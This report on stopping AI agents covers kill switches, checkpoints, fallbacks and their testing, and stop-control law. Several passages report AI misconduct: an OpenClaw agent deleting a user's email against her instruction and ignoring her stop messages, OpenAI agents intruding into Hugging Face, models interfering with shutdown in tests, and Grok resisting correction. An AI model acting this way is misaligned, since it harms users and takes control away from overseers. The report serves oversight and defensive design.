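The controlled part of a stop can injure someone. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. According to Fortune (2023), it then pulled over to the right to get out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet and critically injuring her.

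The pull-over was a safety feature. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) describes it as an attempt to reach a "Minimal Risk Condition", the driverless-car industry's term for a nearly safe state. Transport Topics' *Cruise Recalls Cars After Pedestrian Was Dragged* reports that the software had misclassified the crash as a side collision. Moving out of traffic is sensible after many such collisions. But the software had lost track of the pedestrian and failed to detect her under the car, even though her legs were partly visible on camera, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

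Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. In its recall report, Cruise said that with the new version the car would have stayed stationary. The company estimated that without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, that would be once every three and a half months to three years.

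*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* points out that the car could have avoided dragging the pedestrian by waiting for remote confirmation before it moved. Waymo's cars waited for such confirmation during the San Francisco power cut and blocked the streets, but their situation was different. Their requests were mostly to confirm what to do at ordinary junctions, and thousands arrived together. After a car hits a person, its reading of the scene may well be wrong, and such crashes are rare enough for a remote team to handle each one.

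People who notice a problem also need a way to act on it. Cruise's remote assistance contractors seem to have known almost immediately that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian, but the company's crisis team had to work this out for itself early the next morning.

Software agents can make the same kind of mistake when they clean up after a fault. Suppose the agent migrating allergy records hits an error after moving 4,000 patients' records and deleting the originals. If it concludes that the migration has failed and deletes the unfinished new table, it destroys the only copies of those records. Until someone understands the fault, the agent should make no further changes and leave any deletion to a person.

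### Recording progress and reversing it

A checkpoint is a saved record of what an agent has done and what it was about to do. The program should save one before and after each outside action. If it records only completed steps and is stopped just after the bank pays an invoice, its record won't show the payment. With an earlier entry that reads "about to pay invoice 881", staff know which payment to check with the bank. Checkpoints also limit how much work staff must check after a stop. If the program migrates 10,000 records in batches of 500 and saves a checkpoint after each batch, an abrupt stop leaves at most 500 records in doubt.

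Restoring a checkpoint resets the agent's memory but not the outside world, so an agent restored to a point before it emailed a supplier may well send the email again. The checkpoint may also contain whatever made the agent misbehave. If an attacker's instruction entered the conversation at step 12, restarting from step 20 brings the instruction back. The operator has to go back to step 11, then check what the agent did outside the conversation from step 12 onwards.

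A good backup often makes database changes fully reversible. For most other actions, the best remedy is a compensating action, a new step that makes up for a completed one, such as a refund of a payment to a supplier or a correction to a wrong email. This rarely restores the original situation, because the supplier may already have spent the money and the recipient may have read the email.

Compensating actions usually have to run in reverse order. If the agent created a supplier's account, approved an invoice and paid it, staff should recover the payment, then cancel the approval, then close the account. If they close the account first, the accounting system may have nowhere to record the refund. Compensating actions can also fail. If a job took ten steps and each compensating action works 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, there is about a 10 per cent chance that at least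 one fails and someone has to fix it by hand.

Stopping an agent can also make it harder to undo what the agent has done. If the operator has revoked the agent's access to the payment system, the agent can't request refunds. A separate clean-up account, with permission to request refunds but not to make payments, lets staff reverse its payments without restoring the agent's access.

Some actions, such as publishing a patient's records, cannot be undone. An operator can have the agent do these last, after it has completed and checked every other step that could fail. The Simplex rule that a system must stay where its backup can recover it follows the same logic. The steps are easiest to reorder when the developer writes the workflow in advance. An agent that plans its own work may take the irreversible step first, unless the program holds back that type of action until the other steps are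 done.

### Child agents, scheduled jobs and short-lived credentials

An agent can start other agents, often called child agents or sub-agents, to handle parts of a task. If the pharmacy's agent starts five and each of those starts five more, 31 agents are running, and stopping the first may leave the other 30 running. Before stopping them, the operator has to prevent the agents from starting new ones. Otherwise, if staff stop ten agents a minute while the rest start twelve, the number keeps growing.

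It is easier to stop an agent and its child agents together than one by one. The program can give every agent that descends from the same task a shared identifier and attach it to each of their tool calls. The gateway can then refuse every call with that identifier, including calls from child agents that nobody knew about.

An agent may also have scheduled a job for later, such as a batch of payments at 2 a.m. The computer's scheduler will run the job even if the agent has been stopped. If staff stop the agent at 5 p.m. and overlook the job, the stop will appear to have worked until the payments go out nine hours later. The operator can require agents to create scheduled jobs through a tool that keeps a list of them, and can have each job check just before it runs that its parent task is still authorised. Neither precaution covers a standing order the agent has set up at the bank, which staff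 have to cancel there.

Short-lived credentials limit the damage when the operator misses something. If an agent's credential lasts an hour and nobody can revoke it early, the agent keeps its access for up to an hour after the operator refuses to renew it, or half an hour on average. At 20 changes a minute, the agent could make up to 1,200 further changes in that time, compared with up to 100 if the credential lasted five minutes.

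The disadvantage of short-lived credentials is that agents must renew them more often. A thousand agents with one-hour credentials make about 17 renewals a minute, and with five-minute credentials they make 200. If the service that issues five-minute credentials fails for more than five minutes, every agent loses access, possibly halfway through a payment. Jobs that are dangerous to interrupt may need credentials that last longer, and the operator can reduce the risk of misuse by restricting those credentials to a single task.

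### The agent that deleted a researcher's email

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, found that she couldn't use her phone to stop her agent. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and control by chat message. Willison (2026) quotes her account. She had told the agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to wait for her approval before acting. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

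Her real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, in which the program condenses earlier parts of the conversation to make room for more. Her instruction got lost, and the agent started deleting email. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept issuing commands. She ran to the Mac mini hosting the agent and killed the processes there, as Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports.

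OpenClaw did have a stop command. The program ended the run if the whole message matched a phrase on a list. By default, any other message sent during a run goes to the model as guidance the next time the program calls it, according to the October 2026 version of OpenClaw's *FAQ*. An unofficial copy of a code change, OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, shows that before the change the list contained only "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt", alongside a separate `/stop` command, so none of Yue's messages would have matched.

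In test version 2026.2.24, OpenClaw (2026) added all three phrases she had typed. The release notes don't mention her, and she didn't specify in her accounts which version she was running, so the short list is a likely but unproven explanation.

Matching the whole message prevents "stop by the bank tomorrow" from ending a run, but a panicking user shouldn't have to guess the right wording. A stop button avoids this problem. OpenClaw's browser interface has one, but Yue was typing in a chat app. OpenClaw's current documentation describes an optional setting in which any new message aborts the current run and starts a new one. This would interrupt a runaway agent sooner, but it would also end useful work whenever the user adds a detail.

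A separate fault was that Yue had set the limit through an instruction in the conversation, which compaction could remove. If she had given the agent permission to read the inbox but not to change it, the limit would have held no matter how much of the conversation compaction removed.

OpenClaw's `/stop` command ends the current run, clears waiting messages and stops any sub-agents started from that conversation. The reply gives the number of sub-agents stopped. The command does not stop background processes that the agent has started on the computer. The *FAQ* tells users to ask the agent to kill those, which is reasonable for a forgotten download but not when the agent is misbehaving. In that case, the user has to kill the process on the computer itself, as Yue did.

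### Whose stop command counts

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite problem, in which an agent obeyed a stop command from a stranger. If anyone who can message an agent can stop it, a competitor can halt a firm's work, and a thief can switch off an agent that monitors for fraud. Perez makes a similar point about escalators, where anyone present can press the stop button and a needless stop can injure riders.

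A program can check who sent a command before acting on it. According to the how-to site AllThings.How, OpenClaw drops commands from senders who are not on the user's approved list. This keeps strangers out, but it can also lock out an owner who is using a borrowed phone in an emergency. An operator can prepare for this by registering a second device or a colleague.

The program should do the check, because a model that reads "stop, this is your owner" in an email cannot reliably verify who wrote it. The operator can also set different requirements for stopping and restarting. At the pharmacy, any member of staff could pause the payment agent for ten minutes, since a late invoice does little harm, but only the finance manager could extend the pause or end it early. This arrangement would be riskier for an agent that monitors patients, because even a ten-minute pause could matter.

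In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, which is another reason to run the switch under an account and on a machine that the agent has no permission to change. Such interference is rare in public records of deployed systems. Perez counts two cases of resistance among the 1,213 incidents: a Cruise taxi that drove away from a police officer in 2022, and the Grok chatbot, which kept returning to a political topic in 2025 despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Both can be explained without assuming that the system intended to resist, and most of the incidents happened before capable agents were common.

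### Stopping someone else's agent

Everything so far assumes that whoever wants to stop the agent controls its program, its credentials or the model. The target of an attack usually controls none of these. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Perez writes that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

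Hugging Face could defend its own systems without knowing who was attacking. But a target that can't identify the operator doesn't know whom to ask to shut down the agents, which may also be attacking others. If agents had to present a verifiable identifier to the services they use, a target could find the responsible operator much sooner, though agents using stolen credentials would still be hard to trace.

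Another possibility is a signal that stops any agent that encounters it. Lee, Kim and Park (2026) tested this in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* with KILLBENCH, a set of trials in which web-browsing agents carry out harmful tasks. The signal was text on a web page, and it had to work without access to the agent's model or the servers running it. With the best combination of signal and agent, the agent halted in 98 per cent of trials, excluding those in which it refused the task before encountering the signal. The average was 46 per cent for agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 9 per cent for those running on Google's Gemma 4.

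The signals also stopped legitimate agents. Without a signal, agents on GPT-5.2 completed 79 per cent of a set of harmless tasks. With the signal that best balanced stopping malicious agents against sparing legitimate ones, they completed 22 per cent, and about half of the malicious runs were halted. If 1,000 such agents visited a website and ten were malicious, that signal would halt about five of the ten and prevent about 560 of the other 990 from finishing their tasks.

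These results probably overstate how well such signals would work in practice, because the experimenters made sure the signal reached every agent that didn't refuse the task first. They also ran each combination only once, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.2 with newer models that may respond differently. A malicious operator can choose a model that tends to ignore the signal, so the website's own server offers more reliable protection. It can refuse a payment or a bulk download whether or not the agent obeys the signal.

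## Why untested fallback paths fail, and how they are tested

Operators use kill switches and backup models far less often than a website uses its daily check for suspicious payments, so faults in them can go unnoticed for longer. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant has a backup model from a second supplier, and its access key expires in March. Nobody notices, because the main model answers every question. In September the main model goes down, and every request to the backup fails too. Engineers call this a latent failure, meaning a fault that stays hidden because nobody is using the broken component.

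### How long a fault stays hidden

Let λ be the rate at which the backup silently breaks, and T the time between tests. If breakages happen at random, the chance that the backup has broken by time t after its last successful test is 1 − e^(−λt). An emergency can come at any point between two tests, so the chance that the backup is broken when needed is the average of this over the whole interval:

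1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT).

When λT is small, this is about λT/2, because the backup breaks in a fraction λT of intervals and stays broken for half the interval on average. The table shows the result for an average of one breakage every 100 days.

| Time between tests | Chance that the backup is broken when needed |
|---|---|
| One day | 0.5% |
| One week | 3% |
| 30 days | 14% |
| Three months | 34% |
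| One year | 73% |

The formula assumes that breakages come at a constant rate, that emergencies are independent of breakages, that each test finds every fault, and that staff repair each fault at once. Real backups violate all four assumptions to some degree. For example, an expiring key fails on a known date, and a careless update can break the main model and the backup together. If repairs take two days, the weekly figure rises by nearly 2 percentage points.

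Gaps in test coverage matter most. Suppose a weekly test covers four-fifths of the ways the backup can break, and only a yearly exercise covers the rest. The chance that the backup is broken when needed is then about 31 per cent, compared with 3 per cent if the weekly test covered everything.

Few operators know λ in advance, but they can estimate it from their own tests. If three of 52 weekly tests find a new fault, the backup breaks roughly once every 120 days.

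### Emergency code that nobody had run

Most large programs contain many error handlers, which are small fallbacks that run only when something else has gone wrong. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) examined 198 randomly sampled failures that users had reported in five widely used systems for storing and processing data. All or most users lost access or data in 48 of these failures. In 44 of the 48 (92 per cent), the program had detected an error it could have survived but then handled it wrongly.

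In 35 per cent of the 48 catastrophic failures, the error handler ignored the error or only logged it, shut down the whole system over a minor error, or contained a programmer's note such as "TODO". One unfinished handler took down a cluster of 4,000 machines. In another 23 per cent, running the faulty code once would have exposed the mistake. Simple tests could therefore have caught 58 per cent of the catastrophic failures.

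The 92 per cent figure is a share of catastrophic failures, not of all error handlers. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaves out handlers that worked, because those left no failure to report. One of the five systems, HBase, also supplied 21 of the 48 cases. It is more informative to compare failures within the sample, where wrong error handling played a part in only 25 per cent of those that were not catastrophic. Faults are common in large systems, and the handler often determines whether one becomes an outage.

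AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, by Amazon engineer Jacob Gabrielson, argues that fallbacks are usually a mistake. Amazon uses "fallback" only for switching to a different mechanism that produces the same result, and calls switching to another copy of the same mechanism "failover". By this definition, switching to a second supplier's model is fallback, and switching to another server running the same model is failover.

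Gabrielson's main example is an outage of Amazon's shopping site in about 2001. The site showed a delivery time for each product. It got these times from caches, which stored recent answers, because the database behind them couldn't handle the site's traffic. If a cache failed, the web servers queried the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. The database locked up, the whole site went down, and Amazon's warehouses, which used the same database, stopped worldwide. Without the fallback, customers would only have lost the delivery times.

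A test that switched off one cache would have passed, because the database could handle one server's queries. Gabrielson also finds the design illogical, because Amazon didn't need the cache if the database could handle the load, and the fallback was dangerous if it couldn't. He recommends making the main path more reliable instead of building a fallback.

Engineers at DoorDash, the food-delivery company, disagree. They argue that retries and extra copies of a service can't help when the connection to it is broken, and that a fallback path ensures success whatever happens to the main one. The fallback can fail too, so it doesn't ensure success. But their point applies to the pharmacy, which can't make its supplier's model more reliable or stop a government from ordering the model withdrawn.

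Whether Amazon's objection holds depends partly on how often the operator tests the fallback. Suppose the main model is down for ten hours a year, and the system that switches to the backup causes another five hours of outages through its own faults. At the breakage rate in the table, a backup tested once a year leaves 7.3 hours of the original outage, so the total rises from ten hours to 12.3 and the objection holds. If the backup is tested weekly, about 20 minutes of the original outage remain and the total falls to 5.3 hours, so the objection no longer holds.

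### A kill switch and a rollback that caused damage

On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, caused an outage by using a kill switch. Cloudflare (2025) explains that, to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability, its engineers were increasing how much of each request its firewall could inspect. An internal testing tool didn't support the increase. Since the tool had no effect on customers, the engineers turned it off with a kill switch for disabling malfunctioning firewall rules.

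Cloudflare had used the switch several times before and followed the standard procedure, but had never applied it to a rule whose action was "execute", which runs a further set of rules. The switch correctly skipped those further rules. Later code then tried to read their results, which did not exist, and crashed. The mistake had been in the code for years. Websites that used both an older version of Cloudflare's software and a particular set of rules returned errors to nearly every visitor. These sites accounted for about 28 per cent of the web traffic Cloudflare served.

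The fault began at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network within a minute. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and service returned a minute later. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) discusses the kill switch under the heading "Burned by a system designed to improve reliability".

Cloudflare sends kill-switch commands to all its servers within seconds, with no gradual rollout. That speed is justified for disabling a dangerous rule, but not for disabling a harmless testing tool. If the engineers had first switched off the tool on 1 per cent of servers, the alerts would probably have led them to stop there. Cloudflare has since announced a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small" to prevent the cause of its last two global outages from recurring. It had already planned to release configuration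 changes in stages.

An operator could keep a fast switch for dangerous faults and a staged one for everything else, but staff would rarely use the fast switch, so they would need to test it regularly.

A rollback spread a fault at the trading firm Knight Capital. The US Securities and Exchange Commission set out its findings in a 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, which Knight neither admitted nor denied. Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The router still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, without retesting the function.

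In July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers and reused the marker that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one server. On the morning of 1 August, orders with that marker activated Power Peg there, and because it could no longer detect when an order was complete, it kept sending more orders. Staff tried to fix this by removing the new code from the other seven servers. Power Peg was still on those servers, so the marker now activated it on all eight.

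In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, and the company lost over $460 million. The router stayed connected to the market while staff looked for the cause, and the SEC found that they had no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. An internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

The pharmacy could make the same mistake. If its programmers reuse an old code for "refuse" to mean "renew", an earlier version of the assistant will refuse every renewal. The operator should test a rollback with current data and tools, even if the earlier version worked when it was new.

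### Overload after the switch has worked

A kill switch can stop a fault but leave the operator with a second problem when the system restarts. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's report on its outage of 12 June 2025. Two weeks earlier, Google had added a feature to the program that checks whether each request to its cloud services is authorised and within usage limits. Engineers released the code region by region, but the faulty part needed a certain kind of policy change to run, so it never ran during the gradual release.

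The code had a "red button" to turn the feature off, but no feature flag to let Google enable it gradually. When a policy with blank fields reached every region within seconds, the program crashed worldwide. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes, but the red button was ready only after about 25 minutes, and they finished applying it within 40.

Smaller regions recovered first. In some larger ones, so many copies of the program restarted together that they overloaded their shared database, and one region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover fully. The program lacked randomised exponential backoff, which makes each copy wait a random time before retrying and widens the range of possible waits after every failure. For example, if 10,000 copies at once contact a database that can serve 1,000 a second, most fail, and if they all retry a second later, they overload it again. Spreading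 the retries over 20 seconds reduces the load to about 500 a second.

Customers' automatic retries contribute to the same kind of overload, as Brooker (2022) notes in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, so an operator should limit them before an emergency.

Google promised to spread global data changes gradually. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, asks whether this could cause a different outage, with regions working from inconsistent data. Google also planned to make the checking program fail open, meaning that requests go through when the program fails, and Cloudflare announced a similar change after its own outage. Failing open suits a usage limit better than a filter that keeps weapons questions away from a capable model.

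### Worse answers without an error message

The Cloudflare and Google faults produced errors that monitoring software could count. An AI service can also send requests to the wrong servers and return fluent but worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes such a case. From 5 August 2025, some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming version that could accept a million tokens of text. The error affected 0.8 per cent of the model's requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic divided traffic among its servers increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour on 31 August.

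About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more, because the router tended to send later messages in a conversation to the same server as the first. Anthropic fixed the router on 4 September, a month after the error began, and finished applying the fix to Amazon's cloud two weeks later.

Anthropic's tests missed the routing error, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Two other faults overlapped with the routing error, so users' complaints didn't point to a single cause. One of these faults was also latent, because a workaround added in December 2024 had been hiding it. Engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying fault, and this exposed the deeper one.

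An average over the whole service can hide a bad route almost completely. Suppose a model normally gets 80 per cent of test questions right, but only 60 per cent on the wrong servers. If 0.8 per cent of requests are misrouted, the average falls by 0.16 points. A test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so it would not detect this fall. If the operator sends 100 questions directly to the wrong servers, the 20-point fall is easy to see.

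Anthropic's case involved routing in normal operation, not an emergency fallback, but it is still good evidence that the same model can perform worse in a different setup. The company says it doesn't usually publish this much technical detail, and there is little public evidence of how AI fallbacks performed in 2026. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June must have tested many fallbacks at once, but most of the public information is short status notices about failing requests.

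A more recent cloud incident shows that an outage can continue after failover. On 20 October 2026, an external power fault made workloads unavailable in one zone of Google's europe-west2 region. According to Google Cloud, those workloads then failed over, and the incident affected multiple services in the region and lasted about six hours.

### What is different about AI fallbacks

A backup model from another supplier gives different answers to the same questions, unlike a backup database, which can store the same records as the main one. The pharmacy's programmers may have spent months adjusting the assistant's standing instructions to suit the main model, and the backup may follow the same instructions less reliably. For example, it might give the emergency number only when a customer uses the word "overdose".

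The backup may also accept less text. If a conversation has reached 150,000 tokens and the backup accepts 128,000, the program must either return an error or remove 22,000 tokens. Removing the oldest text could delete the customer's remark that they take warfarin, just as compaction deleted Summer Yue's instruction to her agent.

A backup model can also fail when it uses tools. If it needs tool descriptions in a different format, it may be unable to renew a prescription but still tell the customer that it has done so. A monitor that checks only for error messages will count this as a success.

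Safety tests on the main model don't carry over to the backup either. The operator chose the filter's threshold using the main model's answers, so the filter may miss harmful answers that the backup phrases differently. A linear probe reads the activations of one model, so switching to the backup removes that protection unless the operator has trained a new probe. The backup may have passed its supplier's safety tests without anyone testing it with the pharmacy's instructions, tools and filter, or asking it to continue a conversation that another model began.

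An outage also sends all of the main system's traffic to the backup at once. Suppose 50,000 requests arrive each minute and the backup can answer 30,000. After ten minutes, 200,000 requests are waiting, and a new request waits almost seven minutes. Many customers will have left by then, so the backup uses much of its capacity on answers that nobody reads. It is better for the operator to refuse the excess immediately with a fixed message and reserve capacity for urgent questions.

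AI services also change often, which raises λ. If the pharmacy's team changes the instructions or tools five times a week, and one change in 50 breaks the backup, the backup breaks about once every ten weeks. The team can catch most of these faults by testing the backup after every change, but it still needs scheduled tests for faults that arise elsewhere, such as a supplier retiring the backup model.

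Safety fallbacks are less likely to fail unnoticed than backups reserved for outages, because they are used more often. Anthropic's classifiers send flagged requests to an Opus model every day, so a complete breakdown of that path would soon become obvious.

### Keeping the backup in use

Amazon deals with latent failure by running the fallback continuously. AWS suggests that a service could get answers from both paths and choose between them at random, so that engineers notice when either one fails. The pharmacy could do this more cheaply by sending 1 per cent of ordinary requests to the backup. At 100,000 requests a day, the backup would receive one about every 86 seconds. If it broke completely, an alarm set to trigger after ten consecutive failures would go off in under 15 minutes.

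The service loses little if the backup is nearly as good as the main model. If the backup's answers are worth 90 per cent as much, the service loses a thousandth of its total value. The operator can avoid this loss by copying requests to the backup and discarding its answers, but then pays to run both models. It must also disconnect or simulate any tool that changes something, since otherwise both models might renew the same prescription. The test then doesn't cover the real tools.

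Sending a small amount of traffic to the backup doesn't show whether it can carry the full load. To address this, an operator can divide traffic among several suppliers all the time, with enough spare capacity to lose one. With two suppliers, each must be able to carry all the traffic, so the operator reserves twice the capacity it needs. With three, each must be able to carry half, for a total of 1.5 times the need. In general, n suppliers require n/(n − 1) times the normal capacity. But each extra supplier adds another set of instructions to adjust and another combination to test.

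Some fallbacks don't need a live connection. AWS recommends sending data out before anyone needs it. Amazon does this with the credentials its cloud servers use, which stay valid for hours if new ones stop arriving. The pharmacy can store its overdose message and emergency number in its phone app, which can then show them even when the gateway, both models and the network are down. However, the pharmacy must make sure old copies of the app don't contain a number that no longer works.

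### Drills and deliberate faults

In a drill, the operator moves real traffic to the fallback, perhaps 1 per cent, then 10, then all of it for an hour. This tests the fallback's capacity and whether staff know what to do. Staff may discover that the instructions for handling an outage are stored on the same system the outage would take down. In June 2025, Google's status page went down along with its cloud, which delayed its first public notice by about an hour. Some customers also lost their monitoring because it ran on the same cloud.

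Drills test a backup best at busy times, when a failure also does the most harm. An operator can start at a quiet hour and move to busier ones as the backup passes each drill. The operator should decide beforehand when to abandon a drill, for example if the error rate stays above 2 per cent for a minute.

Cleaning up after a test needs as much care as running it. In October 2011, ten months before its collapse, Knight ran a weekend disaster-recovery test with artificial data. On Monday morning, one trading desk was still using that data to quote prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the fault and added an item to a checklist, but the SEC found that the firm didn't consider more broadly whether its systems could send mistaken orders.

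Manual fallbacks need drills too. Perez argues that failure should be considered normal in complex, tightly coupled systems such as AI agents, and proposes fallbacks that don't depend on AI. Such a fallback avoids faults that two models may share, but it handles far less traffic. If the assistant answers 200 questions a minute and a pharmacist needs five minutes for each, replacing it would take 1,000 pharmacists. If 1 per cent of the questions are urgent, ten pharmacists working continuously could handle those. A drill would show whether the pharmacy can find ten pharmacists at short notice and whether its menu sends them the urgent callers.

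Fault injection means breaking something deliberately to see how the rest of the system responds. Testers can make the main model time out, return a malformed answer or stop halfway through a tool call. They can also make the backup refuse a request, to check that the program doesn't send the request back to the stronger model. Running these tests on a copy of the service takes few resources and doesn't harm customers.

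Injecting random faults is an inefficient way to find rare failures. Yuan and colleagues found that 77 per cent of failures needed more than one event, and that the order of those events usually mattered. With only nine types of event, there are 729 sequences of three. They suggest instead choosing an error handler and constructing a test that makes it run. Most failures didn't need a large test system, since 98 per cent could occur on three machines or fewer and a small automated test could reproduce 77 per cent.

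A test on three machines would not have revealed the problem at Amazon, where the database locked up because many web servers queried it at once. Operators need small tests to find mistakes in the code and large ones to find overload.

### Timing the switch

To test a kill switch, the operator has to use it and measure how long the system takes to stop. Staff can do this on a small group of live servers by noting when they give the command and then checking the records for the last model output or tool call. A control panel that shows "stopped" is weaker evidence, because it may report only that the command was sent. For an agent, the test should include a child agent, a queued payment and a job scheduled for later, and should continue until that job was due to run.

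The test also has to cover each kind of target. Cloudflare names four typical actions for its firewall rules (block, log, skip and execute) and was running two versions of its software, so there were only eight combinations, few enough to test them all. A test on the newer version alone would have passed, because that version was written in a programming language that prevents this type of mistake and handled the "execute" rule correctly.

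Staff should also time the restart and restore service under realistic load. Google's red button would have passed a test that ended when the faulty code stopped running.

A few successful tests are weak evidence of high reliability. If a switch works in all 12 monthly tests, the operator can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above 22 per cent. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 100 uses, the operator needs about 300 successes in a row under constant conditions. An operator can run that many automatic tests on a small group of servers within a year, but can't fully shut down a live service that often, so confidence in full shutdowns has to rest partly on inspecting the design.

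### Testing each route and checking the tests

Testing the whole routed system means sending questions through the same gateway, filters, instructions and tools that customers use, and recording which model answered. After its routing error, Anthropic said it would run quality tests continuously on its production systems, in addition to its regular tests. It also developed tests that can better tell a working setup from a broken one.

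The operator should score each route separately, using both safety questions and ordinary ones. Three models, four sets of tools and five languages make 60 combinations, so testing each with 200 questions takes 12,000 questions per round. Every day, the pharmacy can test the combinations most likely to hurt someone, such as overdose questions sent to the backup, and rotate through the rest each month. The operator needs to replace some questions regularly, because engineers adjust the system until it passes them and they eventually become less useful.

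Operators also tend to overlook faults in their own plans. Before its losses, Knight had reviewed its controls to comply with an SEC rule. In that review, it mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a yearly certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. The SEC found the certificate defective because it didn't state that the controls themselves complied.

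The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it developed and installed software, limited its trading and responded to incidents. An outside reviewer can ask about failures that staff have stopped considering, and has less reason to protect a product launch. But outside review costs money, gives an outsider access to sensitive systems, and relies on someone with an interest in being hired again.

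Outside reviews are also infrequent, so an update in March can break a switch that a consultant checked in January. The consultant should therefore also check the operator's own weekly tests by reading the original records and asking staff, without warning, to run one.

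## Who may order a stop, and what the law requires

The SEC could fine Knight because a rule already required brokers to control how their systems reached the market. Few laws impose a comparable duty on companies that run AI systems. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully specifies how several parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again. The survey counts an EU-wide statute and a narrow rule equally, so it doesn't show what share of AI systems the seven cover.

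### European and Korean law

The best-known legal requirement for a stop control is Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act. It requires suppliers of "high-risk" AI systems to let the people overseeing a system interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. High-risk systems include those used in recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, as well as AI built into certain products that already need safety approval. An agent that only pays a pharmacy's invoices is probably outside these categories.

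Under Article 26(5), the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must suspend use if it has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. It must also inform the supplier and the regulator without undue delay. Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Suppliers may achieve this with backup or fail-safe plans, but the article doesn't require them.

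Perez criticizes stop-button provisions like this one for rarely specifying who may stop the system, when, what counts as a safe state, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time. This criticism only partly applies to the AI Act, because Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and specifies when to suspend use. But the act doesn't define a safe state, set a time limit for the halt, or require a specific test of the button.

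None of these three duties applies yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Under the act, a national regulator can also order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that presents a risk, within at most 15 working days. For general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, the European Commission can ask the supplier to restrict, withdraw or recall the model and can fine a supplier that refuses. These powers resemble a product recall, so they are better suited to a hiring tool that treats applicants unfairly than to an agent that is deleting records now.

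Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. The head of a central government agency can request one to prevent urgent harm to someone's life or body, and the company must comply unless it has a good reason not to. The power doesn't cover purely financial damage, so it would not apply if a faulty agent were losing a bank's customers money.

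### What trading firms must be able to stop

EU financial law is much more exact. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues they are connected to. Firms must also be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order.

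The regulation also requires that compliance staff always have access to the kill function or be able to reach someone who does. Real-time monitoring alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. A firm must be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, and it must test its plans for such disruptions every year. A companion regulation, 2017/584, gives trading venues their own kill function, which they can use, for example, when a firm is technically unable to cancel its orders.

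Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute while its staff looked for the fault. A kill function would have cancelled orders still waiting in the market, but the trades already made would have stood. The European rule likewise applies only to unexecuted orders.

A similar rule for AI agents would require that an operator can cancel any or all queued tool calls and can tell which agent and which user caused each one. This would be practical for the pharmacy's payments, which all go through one tool, but harder for an agent that can use any program on a computer. Trading law can be this precise because every dangerous action is an order in a standard format, sent to a known venue that can also refuse it.

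### American powers and California's two attempts

Congress has not created a general power to stop an AI system. Executive Order 14,409, from June 2026, recognises the risks of advanced models and agents, but Perez points out that it doesn't specify who may order a halt. It also expressly declines to authorise a mandatory licence or clearance before release. According to Perez, state AI laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose, but give nobody the power to interrupt a running system.

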